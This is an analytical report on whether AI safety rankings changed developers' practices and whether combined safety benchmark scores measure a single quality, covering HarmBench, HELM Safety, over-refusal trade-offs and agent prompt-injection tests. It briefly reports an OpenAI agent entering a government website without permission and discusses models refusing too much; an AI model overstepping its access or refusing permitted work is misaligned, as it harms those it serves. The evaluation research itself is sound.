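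Some indicators are also easier for Western companies to satisfy. Three of the ten in Information Sharing cover whether a company has signed the EU's code of practice, reported to a G7 process and followed commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Foreign companies can take part in at least some of these, but a company that sells mainly in China has less reason to. With equal weights, going from an F to an A on all three would add 0.2 points to a company's overall score. DeepSeek would rise to 0.67, just ahead of xAI, and Z.ai would rise to 1.08, still well behind Meta's 1.32. This bias could change the order near the bottom of the table, but it isn't large enough by itself to move a Chinese company into the top four.

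The domain grades give some support to the broader charge. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both have a C- in Current Harms, higher than Meta and xAI, and much of the evidence in that domain comes from outside tests. Both have an F in Risk Assessment, where reviewers depend on what a company reveals about its own testing. This gap could arise because the index missed unpublished work, or because the two companies trained their models well but did little formal risk assessment. An outsider can't tell these explanations apart without seeing what the companies file with regulators.

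Language and press coverage can also work in Chinese companies' favour. American lawsuits and investigative journalism lowered the Current Harms scores of Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Similar harms in China might get less coverage, or coverage that an English-speaking research team is less likely to find. The institute did find some, including a case of retaliation against a whistleblower at Alibaba, and one of its seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing.

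Location doesn't explain the lowest scores. Mistral, which scored lowest, is French, works under EU law and publishes in English, and the three failing companies come from three continents.

### How the companies answer

Ranked companies have said little in public about the rankers' independence. When journalists asked for comment on the December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, xAI replied "Legacy media lies," which The Philadelphia Inquirer described as an apparently automated response. The reply was aimed at the press and didn't mention the institute, its grades or its indicators.

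Google DeepMind told reporters that it would keep improving safety and governance as its models became more capable. OpenAI said it shares its safety frameworks, evaluations and research "to help advance industry standards", The American Bazaar reported. Neither company disputed the ranking. Anthropic, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud didn't immediately respond.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, has been much more outspoken, but about the safety debate in general. In June 2026, franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reported that Mensch had accused American rivals of "marketing de la peur" (fear marketing) and of wanting regulation to stop competitors from catching up. In September, Mensch told CNBC that the American debate was "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, places this remark in a month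 when an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website without permission and OpenAI had cancelled the release of a model that didn't meet its safety standards. Neither remark was a reply to the July index, which ranked Mistral last.

Mensch told CNBC that companies need systems to contain AI agents, and that Mistral gives its business customers tools to monitor theirs. These remarks suggest a substantive reply Mistral might make, which is that safety is mostly a matter of controlling what a model can do inside a customer's business, and that a developer can do this well without a plan for superintelligence. Mensch has an obvious interest in this view, since Mistral is raising money to catch up with the American companies and has no plans to slow down. The argument would also leave much of Mistral's result unexplained. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral's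 models did much worse than most others on public safety tests, and a model's score on those tests doesn't depend on what its developer thinks about superintelligence.

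## Whether developers changed their practices after low rankings

The Future of Life Institute wants its AI Safety Index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". It has published four editions, so readers can compare what it asked of each company with what the company then did. The table shows every grade and score. The December 2024 figures come from the institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). The first two editions list Z.ai under its old name, Zhipu AI.

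| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
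| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |
| *Indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

### How comparable the editions are

Small changes in scores are hard to interpret because the index itself has changed. Between July and December 2025, for example, the Information Sharing domain grew from six indicators to ten, and the institute replaced two of the Current Harms tests with tests from the Center for AI Safety. Only four reviewers (David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell) have served on all four panels.

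Six companies appear in every edition. Their average score rose from 1.25 to 1.57 to 1.74, then fell to 1.63. The biggest rise came when the institute cut its indicators from 42 to 33, so it is unclear how much of that rise reflected real improvement.

DeepSeek's record suggests that a score can move a lot without much change in a company's practices. Its score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 in five months, then fell to 0.47 seven months later. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited DeepSeek with helping to set standards and with having employees who spoke more openly about the risks of advanced AI. But DeepSeek had no safety framework in any of the three editions and never answered the survey. Because its score moved by more than half a point in both directions, a change of 0.1 or 0.2 at another company is weak evidence that the company changed its practices.

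Companies at the bottom haven't improved steadily. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had the lowest scores in July 2025, gained more than anyone else by December, and had lost much of that gain by the following July. Some of this is probably regression to the mean. A company comes last partly because it is weak and partly because it was unlucky in that edition's reviewers and indicators. The bad luck usually doesn't repeat, so the lowest companies would tend to rise in the next edition even if the index had no effect on them.

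Survey participation is easier to interpret. Three of seven companies (OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI) answered for July 2025. Five of eight answered for December, when Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined. Meta then joined and xAI dropped out, leaving five of nine. Tegmark told Axios that companies initially had little or no interest in the survey and that it is "already having an impact in internal discussions". Tegmark is well placed to hear about such discussions but also has a stake in the index's success. The article doesn't name a decision that the survey changed.

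### What the institute asked for and what companies did

The Future of Life Institute gives each company recommendations along with its grades. This table compares some of those recommendations with what the institute reported in July 2026.

| Company | Recommendation | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Answer the survey (December 2025) | Meta answered it. |
| Meta | Make risk assessments broader and more rigorous (December 2025) | Meta ran more internal and external tests, though none for manipulation. |
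| Meta | Set up oversight bodies with real power (December 2025) | Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment. |
| xAI | Set procedures for acting on signs of risk (December 2025) | No procedure links xAI's danger thresholds to its deployment decisions. |
| xAI | Publish a whistleblowing policy (July 2025) | xAI has not published one. |
| OpenAI | Open more channels for independent audit (December 2025) | OpenAI had strong external testing, but it finished only after broad internal use of the model. |
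| OpenAI | Make danger thresholds measurable (December 2025) | The institute repeated the recommendation. |
| OpenAI | Lobby less against state AI safety laws (December 2025) | Reviewers found OpenAI more hostile to safety regulation than Anthropic. |
| Anthropic | Publish a whistleblowing policy (July 2025) | Anthropic has published one. |
| Anthropic | Use credibly independent evaluators (December 2025) | Anthropic promised third-party audits, but a reviewer found no independent audit so far. |
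| Anthropic | Replace loosely defined thresholds with quantitative ones (December 2025) | The institute repeated the recommendation. |

Companies mostly published or sent documents. The testing at Meta and OpenAI is more impressive, because a company has to run tests before it can report them.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but it would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai, which had been just ahead of it, both fell below 0.9. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta's score rose. The other seven lost an average of 0.22 points. If they lost points because the new panel was stricter, Meta improved by more than its score suggests.

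Meta's grades rose in four domains, including Safety Frameworks, where it went from a D+ to a C- after publishing more detail on how it identifies risks and models threats. Its biggest rise was in Information Sharing, from a D- to a D+. With equal weights, answering the survey added at most 0.067 points, just under a third of Meta's total gain of 0.22. Reviewers also noticed a change in Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI after the company reshuffled its leadership, which could explain some of the improvement independently of the index.

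xAI lost 0.52 points and fell from fourth place to seventh. Its grades fell most clearly in Governance and Accountability, from a D to an F, and in Information Sharing, from a C to a D. The reports about Grok's sexual images can't explain most of the loss, because xAI already had an F for Current Harms in December 2025. Every F is below 0.7, so that domain can account for at most 0.12 points.

According to the institute, xAI did not return the survey, for the first time since the first edition. Information Sharing had been xAI's best domain, and answering the survey was one of the easiest ways to protect that grade. A company that cared about its rank would probably have kept doing so.

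OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C in July 2026, but its score fell by only 0.03 points. Between December 2024 and July 2025, its score had risen by 0.78 points, the largest gain by any company between two editions of the Future of Life Institute's index. The institute gave several reasons for OpenAI's second place in July 2025, including that it was the only company to have published its whistleblowing policy. But OpenAI published the policy only after journalists had revealed its restrictive non-disparagement clauses, so the press probably deserves more credit for that change than the index.

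In July 2025, the institute then pressed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish their full policies "to match OpenAI's transparency standard". By December, Anthropic had shared more details and promised a public version, which it had published by July 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta had partly complied, by giving the institute details or publishing related material such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline, while xAI had done neither.

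This is the best example of a company doing what the index recommended, and it fits the idea that companies copy their peers. But the company that fully complied already ranked first. If low grades were the main source of pressure, Meta and xAI should have acted first.

Anthropic has led every edition, though it hasn't improved in every way. In July 2025, the institute praised it for running the only trials with human participants on biological risk. A year later, Anthropic still ranked first, but neither it nor any other company had run such a trial on the flagship model that the index assessed. Anthropic may have considered its earlier trials sufficient.

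### The pause pledges

Keeping a promise to stop development could cost a company much more than adopting a whistleblowing policy. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all promised, in some form, to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. The institute reported that all four had weakened or dropped that promise by July 2026.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what the company's competitors do. OpenAI's updated framework allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backslid.

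Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has expressed support for a pause. All three would stop only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical, verifiable terms.

The retreat did little harm to these companies' grades in the index. Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from a C+ to a B-, and Meta's rose too. OpenAI's stayed at a C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell, from a C+ to a C. Reviewers grade the framework as a whole, and presumably gave credit for detail the companies had added elsewhere. The grades might have been higher if the companies had kept their pledges, but a company couldn't have seen that from its letter grade alone.

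These are also the four highest-ranked companies, and none of them lost a place. A ranking compares companies with one another, so it puts little pressure on competitors that all weaken the same promise. Absolute grades could in principle penalise them all, but in this case the overall scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fell by between 0.01 and 0.07 points.

### Separating the effect of rankings from the effect of laws

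Governments were asking for similar documents in the same period. The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The institute also lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as state laws that were in force or about to take effect.

The institute itself connects the new frameworks with these laws, reporting that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Its grading sheets also match indicators to provisions in the laws, so Meta's grade would have gone up even if it had expanded its framework purely to satisfy regulators.

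The laws don't explain everything either. Mistral is based in the EU but had no framework in July 2026, so operating under the AI Act hadn't been enough to produce one. There may be a legal reason, such as duties that don't yet apply to its models.

A researcher could separate the two causes by looking at companies that the laws cover but the index doesn't, perhaps Amazon or Microsoft. The researcher would score every company's framework against a fixed checklist, before and after an edition of the index. The effect of the ranking would then be roughly

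(R₁ − R₀) − (U₁ − U₀),

where R is the average score of the ranked companies, U is the average score of the unranked ones, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after. If the ranked companies improved by 12 points and the unranked ones by 9, the laws and other shared causes would account for about 9 of the 12 points and the ranking for about 3. This method would understate the ranking's effect if staff at Amazon also read the index and acted on it. It would overstate the effect if the ranked companies were also under more pressure from the press.

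Timing is of limited use in telling whether a company changed its practices because of a ranking or a law. A company that responds to a ranking should act soon after publication, while one that responds to a law should act shortly before a deadline. But the index now comes out twice a year and the legal deadlines are close together, so almost any change fits both patterns.

Practices that only the ranker asks for are better evidence of the index's influence. No law requires a company to answer the institute's survey, so the three companies that started answering after July 2025 very probably did so because of the index. The pause pledges were also voluntary, and companies withdrew them. Without a legal requirement, the index seems to have led companies to spend a few weeks of staff time, but not to keep a promise that could delay a product.

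Whistleblowing policies are harder to classify. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblower protections among its indicators partly because they appear in recent regulation. Anthropic may therefore have published its policy for legal reasons as well as to match OpenAI.

Companies' internal records would be the most direct evidence. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of how an index affected companies in another industry. In 2018, the Ranking Digital Rights index assessed 26 large technology and telecoms companies on privacy and freedom of expression. Kogen later reviewed the index's internal documents, interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. Nobody seems to have done a similar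 study of an AI safety ranking.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford's transparency index has a longer history than the AI Safety Index and gives better evidence about why scores moved.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100 | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Companies that submitted reports | None requested | 14 of 19 contacted | 7 of 23 contacted |
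| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged |

The Stanford team searched for public information for the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Six months later, it kept the same indicators for the second edition but asked companies to report on themselves. All eight developers included in both editions raised their scores, by an average of 19 points. AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained 1.

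Bommasani and colleagues recorded new disclosures separately from information the team had missed the first time. On average, companies published new information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score, about two thirds of the total rise. For instance, AI21 Labs and Writer disclosed the carbon emissions from building their main models. This is the clearest evidence that a ranking changed what AI developers do, because the companies released the information while taking part in it.

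Companies tended to make the easy disclosures first. Of the 14 developers, 12 described their models' risks, but only five earned the point for evaluating unintentional harm and four for evaluating intentional harm. Much of the improvement on data labour came from companies clarifying that they used no outside labour.

Bommasani and colleagues also tried to test whether being ranked had caused the improvement. They took the idea from two audits of face recognition systems. The first, in 2017, found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups in systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii. A year later, those three systems had improved considerably, while systems from Amazon and Kairos, which weren't in the first audit, had gaps about as large as the other three had in 2017. The first audit therefore probably caused the three systems' improvement.

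The transparency index doesn't show the same pattern. In 2024, the six developers new to the index averaged 57.5, only a point below the eight returning developers, so having been ranked before seems to have made little difference by itself. The team asked both groups for reports, which may have had a larger effect. The comparison is imperfect, because the newcomers could have read the 2023 results. Three of the six newcomers also released their models openly, compared with three of the eight returning developers, and open developers usually score higher.

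Some developers told the 2024 team that they took part in the index because customers had asked about the transparency of their products. This directly supports the idea that rankings influence developers through buyers, although it concerns participation in the index rather than safety itself.

Much of the progress seemed to disappear in 2025. Stanford University (2025) reported that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. OpenAI lost 14 points, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google and AI21 Labs each lost less than 10. IBM's and Writer's scores rose. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in the first edition to the bottom two in the third.

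The new indicators account for some of this. Wan and colleagues raised the standard for several items, and no longer gave credit, for example, for describing a model's abilities as "text generation". Only nine indicators stayed the same, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a company became more secretive. Some companies did, however, disclose less than before. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but didn't disclose them for its 2025 model.

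Participation fell from 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral both submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers compiled their information instead. Anthropic's score fell by only 5 points and Mistral's by 37, so failing to submit a report doesn't by itself explain Mistral's drop. Among the companies that declined altogether, one said it wasn't an AI developer and another said its team was too busy. A third said this kind of transparency didn't suit a company that sells to businesses, although the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

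Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. They base this on Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scoring in the middle of the table. Such a modest effect is plausible, but DeepSeek scored 32 in its first appearance, without answering the request for a report, and Meta scored 31 in its third, so a company can evidently reach the middle of the table without having been ranked before.

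The 2025 transparency index seems to have led some companies to disclose how they protect their models from theft, which outsiders could rarely check. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 11 of 16 companies that had committed to the White House to secure their models had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed their measures, and the researchers say some did so because of the index. However, the two groups of companies differ, and a company can disclose its measures without spending more on them.

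### Responses to evaluations in general

The broadest evidence on how developers react to outside findings is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models and then narrowed these down:

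- 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.
- 179 of those met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.
- 154 of the 179, or 86%, had no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

The researchers counted a measure as a response only if it was specific, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and if the company publicly documented it and attributed it to the finding. They found such responses to only 25 findings. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases led to binding action.

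A company that didn't respond publicly may still have acted. It may have fixed the problem and kept quiet, because announcing a fix can draw attention to the weakness in older versions. It may have already known about the problem from its own tests, or dealt with it in the next model without mentioning the outside report. So the share of findings that companies acted on could be well above 14%. It could also be lower, if companies credited outside evaluators with changes they had already planned.

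The study also covers evaluations of every kind, so its figures can't show whether companies respond more to rankings than to reports on a single model. A researcher could test this with the same data by marking which findings came from rankings and comparing response rates, but with only 25 responses in total, the answer would be rough. If 40 of the 179 findings came from rankings, five or six of them would have drawn responses at the overall rate, and it would probably take ten or more to suggest that companies respond more to rankings.

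The Belfer Center study shows that outsiders can rarely trace a developer's change to a finding. This makes it hard to argue that rankings work, since publicly attributed changes would be the most convincing evidence, and equally hard to argue that they don't.

### Which view fits the record best

Of the three views, the record best fits the one that developers improve what rankers count, though only in its mild version, where a score rises and the rest of the safety work stays the same. Companies answered surveys, published policies and disclosed facts they already had. They mostly left their thresholds vague and their executives' powers intact. There is no sign in these cases that a company moved staff or money away from uncounted safety work to raise its score, but developers don't publish the budgets that would reveal such a shift.

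Rankings can change developers' conduct, at least on disclosure, as the more hopeful view holds. But its prediction that the lowest-ranked companies would change most has mostly not held up. Z.ai hadn't published a safety framework by July 2026, even though the institute had reminded it a year earlier of its promise to publish one, made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. DeepSeek had ignored similar requests in two editions.

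Less evidence suggests that developers ignore rankings because they distrust the rankers. Mistral told Axios that the AI Safety Index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own controls. But the companies with the most to lose from an unfair grade have answered the institute's survey. None of the three reasons that Wan and colleagues report for declining to take part was about bias, though companies that think a ranking is biased may not say so.

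Better evidence would come from companies' internal records and from a comparison with unranked developers that face the same laws. Meta would be a good company to study first because it improved while the others fell. It also had a change of leadership and new legal duties in the same period, and its staff could say which of these led it to expand its framework. The most telling change would be a burdensome one that no law required, such as giving its board the power to stop a release.

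## Whether a combined safety score measures one thing

Suppose a public library is choosing a chatbot for its visitors from a leaderboard that averages two tests. Model A refuses 95% of requests for help with weapons but protects personal information in only 65% of trials. Model B has the opposite results, so both average 80. If A's developer then raises its weapons result to 97%, A moves ahead with 81, but this means only that A has the higher average. The library should probably still choose B, because its visitors will share personal details far more often than they ask for help with weapons.

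The average would be more informative if models that did well on one test usually did well on the other. The ranking would then stay much the same however the publisher weighted the tests, and the score could represent a quality that both tests measure. Researchers can check for this pattern by comparing many models' results, and several teams did so in 2026.

### How much of HELM Safety still separates models

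In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited version 1.17.0 of HELM Safety, using the 81 models with complete results. They asked whether the leaderboard measures even one narrow quality, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of the leaderboard's five tests could plausibly measure this tendency.

A reply counted as a pass only if both of the leaderboard's model judges gave it a perfect score. Even by this strict standard, SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful half of XSTest are saturated, with average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94. Of the four tests, only HarmBench, at 0.67, still separates the models well. The other three can still identify a weak model, but scores of 92 and 94 on the 100 requests in SimpleSafetyTests are practically the same.

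Saturation is common in AI testing generally. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated. Newer benchmarks were only somewhat less likely to be saturated (43% of those under two years old, compared with 55% of those over five).

The fifth test in HELM Safety is BBQ, the multiple-choice test of stereotypes. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and found that BBQ's accuracy score ranks models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. Either prejudice or poor reasoning may cause a model to fail to identify questions that give too little information to answer.

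HELM Safety's average therefore combines three tests that barely separate most models, one that may partly measure reasoning, and HarmBench.

### One ability or several

Stewart and colleagues then examined HarmBench using item response theory, a method from human testing. It treats each model as a student and each request as an exam question. From the full table of passes and failures, it estimates an ability for each model and two properties of each request, its difficulty and its discrimination. Discrimination is how sharply a request separates models just above its difficulty from those just below. The chance that a model passes is

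P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the request's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of passing a request with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. If the discrimination is 3, its chance rises to 95%.

If HarmBench measures one thing, a single ability score per model should be enough to predict that model's answers. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers, fitted different versions of the formula to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. They did this five times, hiding different answers each time.

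They scored the predictions by log-loss, which averages −ln(p), where p is the probability the formula gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better. Giving every answer a 50% chance would score 0.693.

| Assumption about what drives the answers | Log-loss on hidden answers |
|---|---|
| One ability, with requests differing only in difficulty | 0.330 |
| One ability, with requests also differing in discrimination | 0.470 |
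| One ability, as above, plus a minimum chance of passing each request | 0.322 |
| Two to ten abilities, left unnamed | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Three abilities, one for each type of request | 0.258 |
| Seven abilities, one for each type of harm | 0.255 |

The best version with one ability scored 0.322, which corresponds to giving the true outcome a typical probability of 72%. The version with three abilities scored 0.258, or about 77%, and did better in all five rounds.

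The 0.470 is odd and probably makes the single ability look worse than it is. The version that produced it includes the simpler one above it as a special case, so it should fit the visible answers at least as well. The paper's fit statistics imply that it fitted them much worse, which suggests that the fitting procedure went wrong. Comparing 0.322 with 0.258 is fairer.

The three named abilities match HarmBench's types of request: 199 direct requests for something harmful, 99 that come with a longer scenario, and 100 for copyrighted text. Models' abilities on the first two types correlate at 0.79. Ability on the copyright requests correlates with the other two at only 0.45 and 0.60, probably because reproducing a text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training.

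The copyright requests account for much of the result. When Stewart and colleagues removed them and compared one ability with two, the gain from the extra ability was 0.015, versus 0.064 in the main analysis. The two gains come from slightly different comparisons, but they suggest that refusing direct requests and refusing requests within scenarios are nearly the same ability.

Other evidence suggests that refusal is close to a single quality. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) looked for separate abilities behind models' refusals of different kinds of harm and concluded that models refuse very different harms mainly through one shared mechanism.

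Safety scores usually cover more than refusal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed 134 models' results on eight safety tests and found that one underlying factor explained 47% of the variation between models, while three factors explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, and found almost no correlation between the first two. They aren't certain that there are three factors rather than two, but a single factor fitted the data badly.

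One of the eight tests measures over-refusal, and models that did well on two of the main refusal tests tended to do badly on it, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. An unweighted average doesn't show this trade-off. Five of the eight tests give higher scores for refusing harmful requests. If a developer made its model refuse more of everything, and the model gained six points on each of those five tests but lost 20 on the over-refusal test, its average would rise by 1.25 points.

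### Whether it matters who built the model

If HarmBench measured only willingness to refuse, two models of equal ability should have the same chance of passing any particular request, whichever developer made them. Stewart and colleagues tested this with 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated ability, then compared how often each developer's models passed each request within a band. To decide how big a difference had to be to count, they simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developer had no effect.

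When models were matched on a single ability, one method identified 13 of the 398 usable requests as favouring one developer or the other, and a second method identified 17. When models were matched separately on each of the three types of request, those counts fell to one and two, respectively.

Suppose one developer's models handle direct requests better and another's handle copyright requests better. Two models with the same overall ability will then differ on both types, and one developer's models will seem to have an advantage on many individual requests. Most of these differences disappear when the models compared have the same ability on that type of request.

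They may not disappear as completely as those numbers suggest. The researchers used a very strict cutoff, which allowed only a 5% chance of even one false alarm across all the requests they tested together. They also report a looser cutoff, which should flag about 20 of the 398 requests by chance. It flagged 94 when the main method matched models on a single ability, and still flagged 50 after matching by type.

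The test has other limits. The ability estimates come from the same requests the researchers were testing, so they can absorb real differences between developers. The groups are small, and models from the same developer aren't independent cases because they share training methods. If the researchers matched models using the version of the formula that fitted badly, some of the original flags may also come from poor matching.

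The test therefore gives a buyer little reason to prefer either developer. The two groups' raw pass rates were also close, at 0.87 for OpenAI and 0.89 for Anthropic.

### The scorer can matter more than the questions

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how much the choice of judge affects a model's results. It used five harm tests whose categories all come from AI providers' usage policies. Each test's requests were paired with each test's scorer (its judge model, instructions, scale and threshold), giving 25 combinations.

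The researchers ran 13 open models, including three with their refusal behaviour removed and six popular fine-tuned versions, some specialised in finance or medicine. Each model answered each request once, so all five scorers judged the same replies.

The scorers gave widely different results. On ForbiddenQuestions, the test's original scorer rated 97% of replies unsafe, because it counts almost any answer as harmful. For replies to the same requests, the other four scorers gave rates of about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12%. The lowest rate came from JailbreakBench's scorer, which counts a reply as unsafe only if it includes specific harmful details.

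Changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate by 15.5 percentage points (the median standard deviation), compared with 9.9 points for changing the requests. The scorer had the larger effect for eight of the 13 models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this suggestive because the sample is small and the result only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05).

A scorer that is equally harsh on every model changes their scores but not their order, so the researchers also ranked the models under each combination. They left out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it barely distinguished between the models. The models at the top and bottom of the rankings mostly stayed there. Google's Gemma-2 was always among the three safest, and two of the models without refusal behaviour were always among the four least safe. The ranks of the six most stable models had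 standard deviations of at most 0.78 places.

Rankings were much less stable for seven models with average places between about sixth and tenth, counting from the least safe. Their standard deviations ranged from 1.30 to 2.57 places. One finance model moved across nine of the 13 places, depending on the requests and the scorer.

This fits the common view that first and last place are more reliable than the middle, but part of the pattern comes from the experiment's setup. A model at either end of a table can move in only one direction. The least safe models here were also easy to identify because their refusal behaviour had been deliberately removed. A leaderboard of commercial models usually has no such entries, so more of its ranking may be as unstable as the middle was here.

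Khan and Hadfield-Menell also found that agreement between the tests depends on the type of harm. On average, the tests' rankings of the models correlated at 0.84 for fraud, 0.29 for privacy, and below 0.4 for political campaigning and for hate, harassment and violence. Many of the replies that were hardest to judge discussed a sensitive subject without giving usable instructions, or refused and then explained at length. Our imaginary library, which was mainly concerned with privacy, could therefore learn less from a privacy ranking than from a fraud ranking.

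Tests that measure different things can also agree because they are scored in similar ways. Desai and colleagues found that two tests ranked models more alike if both used a language model as the judge, and that this shared method predicted agreement better than whether the tests were said to measure the same thing. Two leaderboards with similar judges may agree for that reason alone.

### Three agent tests, three different orders

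An AI agent is a model that takes actions with tools, such as sending emails or moving files. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety tests for agents, three of which had results for the same 18 models. In R-Judge, a model reads a record of an agent's actions and decides whether they were safe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists instructions hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes.

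The table shows where some models rank out of 18, based on Wang and colleagues' scores. The R-Judge ranks use the share of harmless records that a model labels harmless.

| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1st | 6th | 4th |
| Nova-Lite | 2nd | 5th | 5th |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 6th | 1st | 13th |
| Mistral-Nemo | 5th | 16th | 15th |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18th | 17th | 1st |

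Llama-3.1-8B is the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm and one of the two worst on the other tests. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a small model can score well because it can't complete the task.

If one model beats another on all three tests, it ranks higher however a publisher weights the tests. In about 30% of the 153 possible pairs among the 18 models, one model is at least as good as the other on all three tests. We would expect about 25% even if the three tests' rankings were unrelated. For most pairs, then, the publisher's choice of weights can decide which model ranks higher.

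The tests measure different behaviour, so their disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid, but a buyer can't use one in place of another.

Wang and colleagues also warn against relying on results from only a few models. Across 18 models, the rank correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was +0.02. With results for only seven, it was −0.64, which could have suggested that models better at recognising harmless activity are more willing to do harm. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

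Even 18 models are too few to settle the matter. When a single developer's models were left out, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on the developer. The problem is worse for very small tables, such as the four-model one FAR.AI used to launch its leaderboard. Two unrelated rankings of four models have a correlation of 0.8 or stronger, positive or negative, a third of the time.

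The choice of statistic can also distort a ranking. R-Judge's headline score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of records that are unsafe. With 52.7% of records unsafe, it would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested. The measure in the table above has the opposite flaw, because a program that always answered "safe" would get a perfect score. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe ones, would give both programs 0.5.

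### Do safety scores mostly track capability?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known version of the charge that safety tests can mostly measure general ability. The paper uses its title to mean presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. If a safety test mostly measures ability, a developer can improve its score by training a larger model, without doing any safety work.

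To test the charge, Ren and colleagues took the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined each model's results into one capability score, using the direction in which the models differed most. That score accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They then calculated its rank correlation with scores on each safety test, which were arranged so that higher always meant safer.

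| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions with enough information | Answering correctly about social groups | 0.77 |
| BBQ, questions without enough information | Avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 |
| HarmBench with jailbreaks | Resisting attacks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
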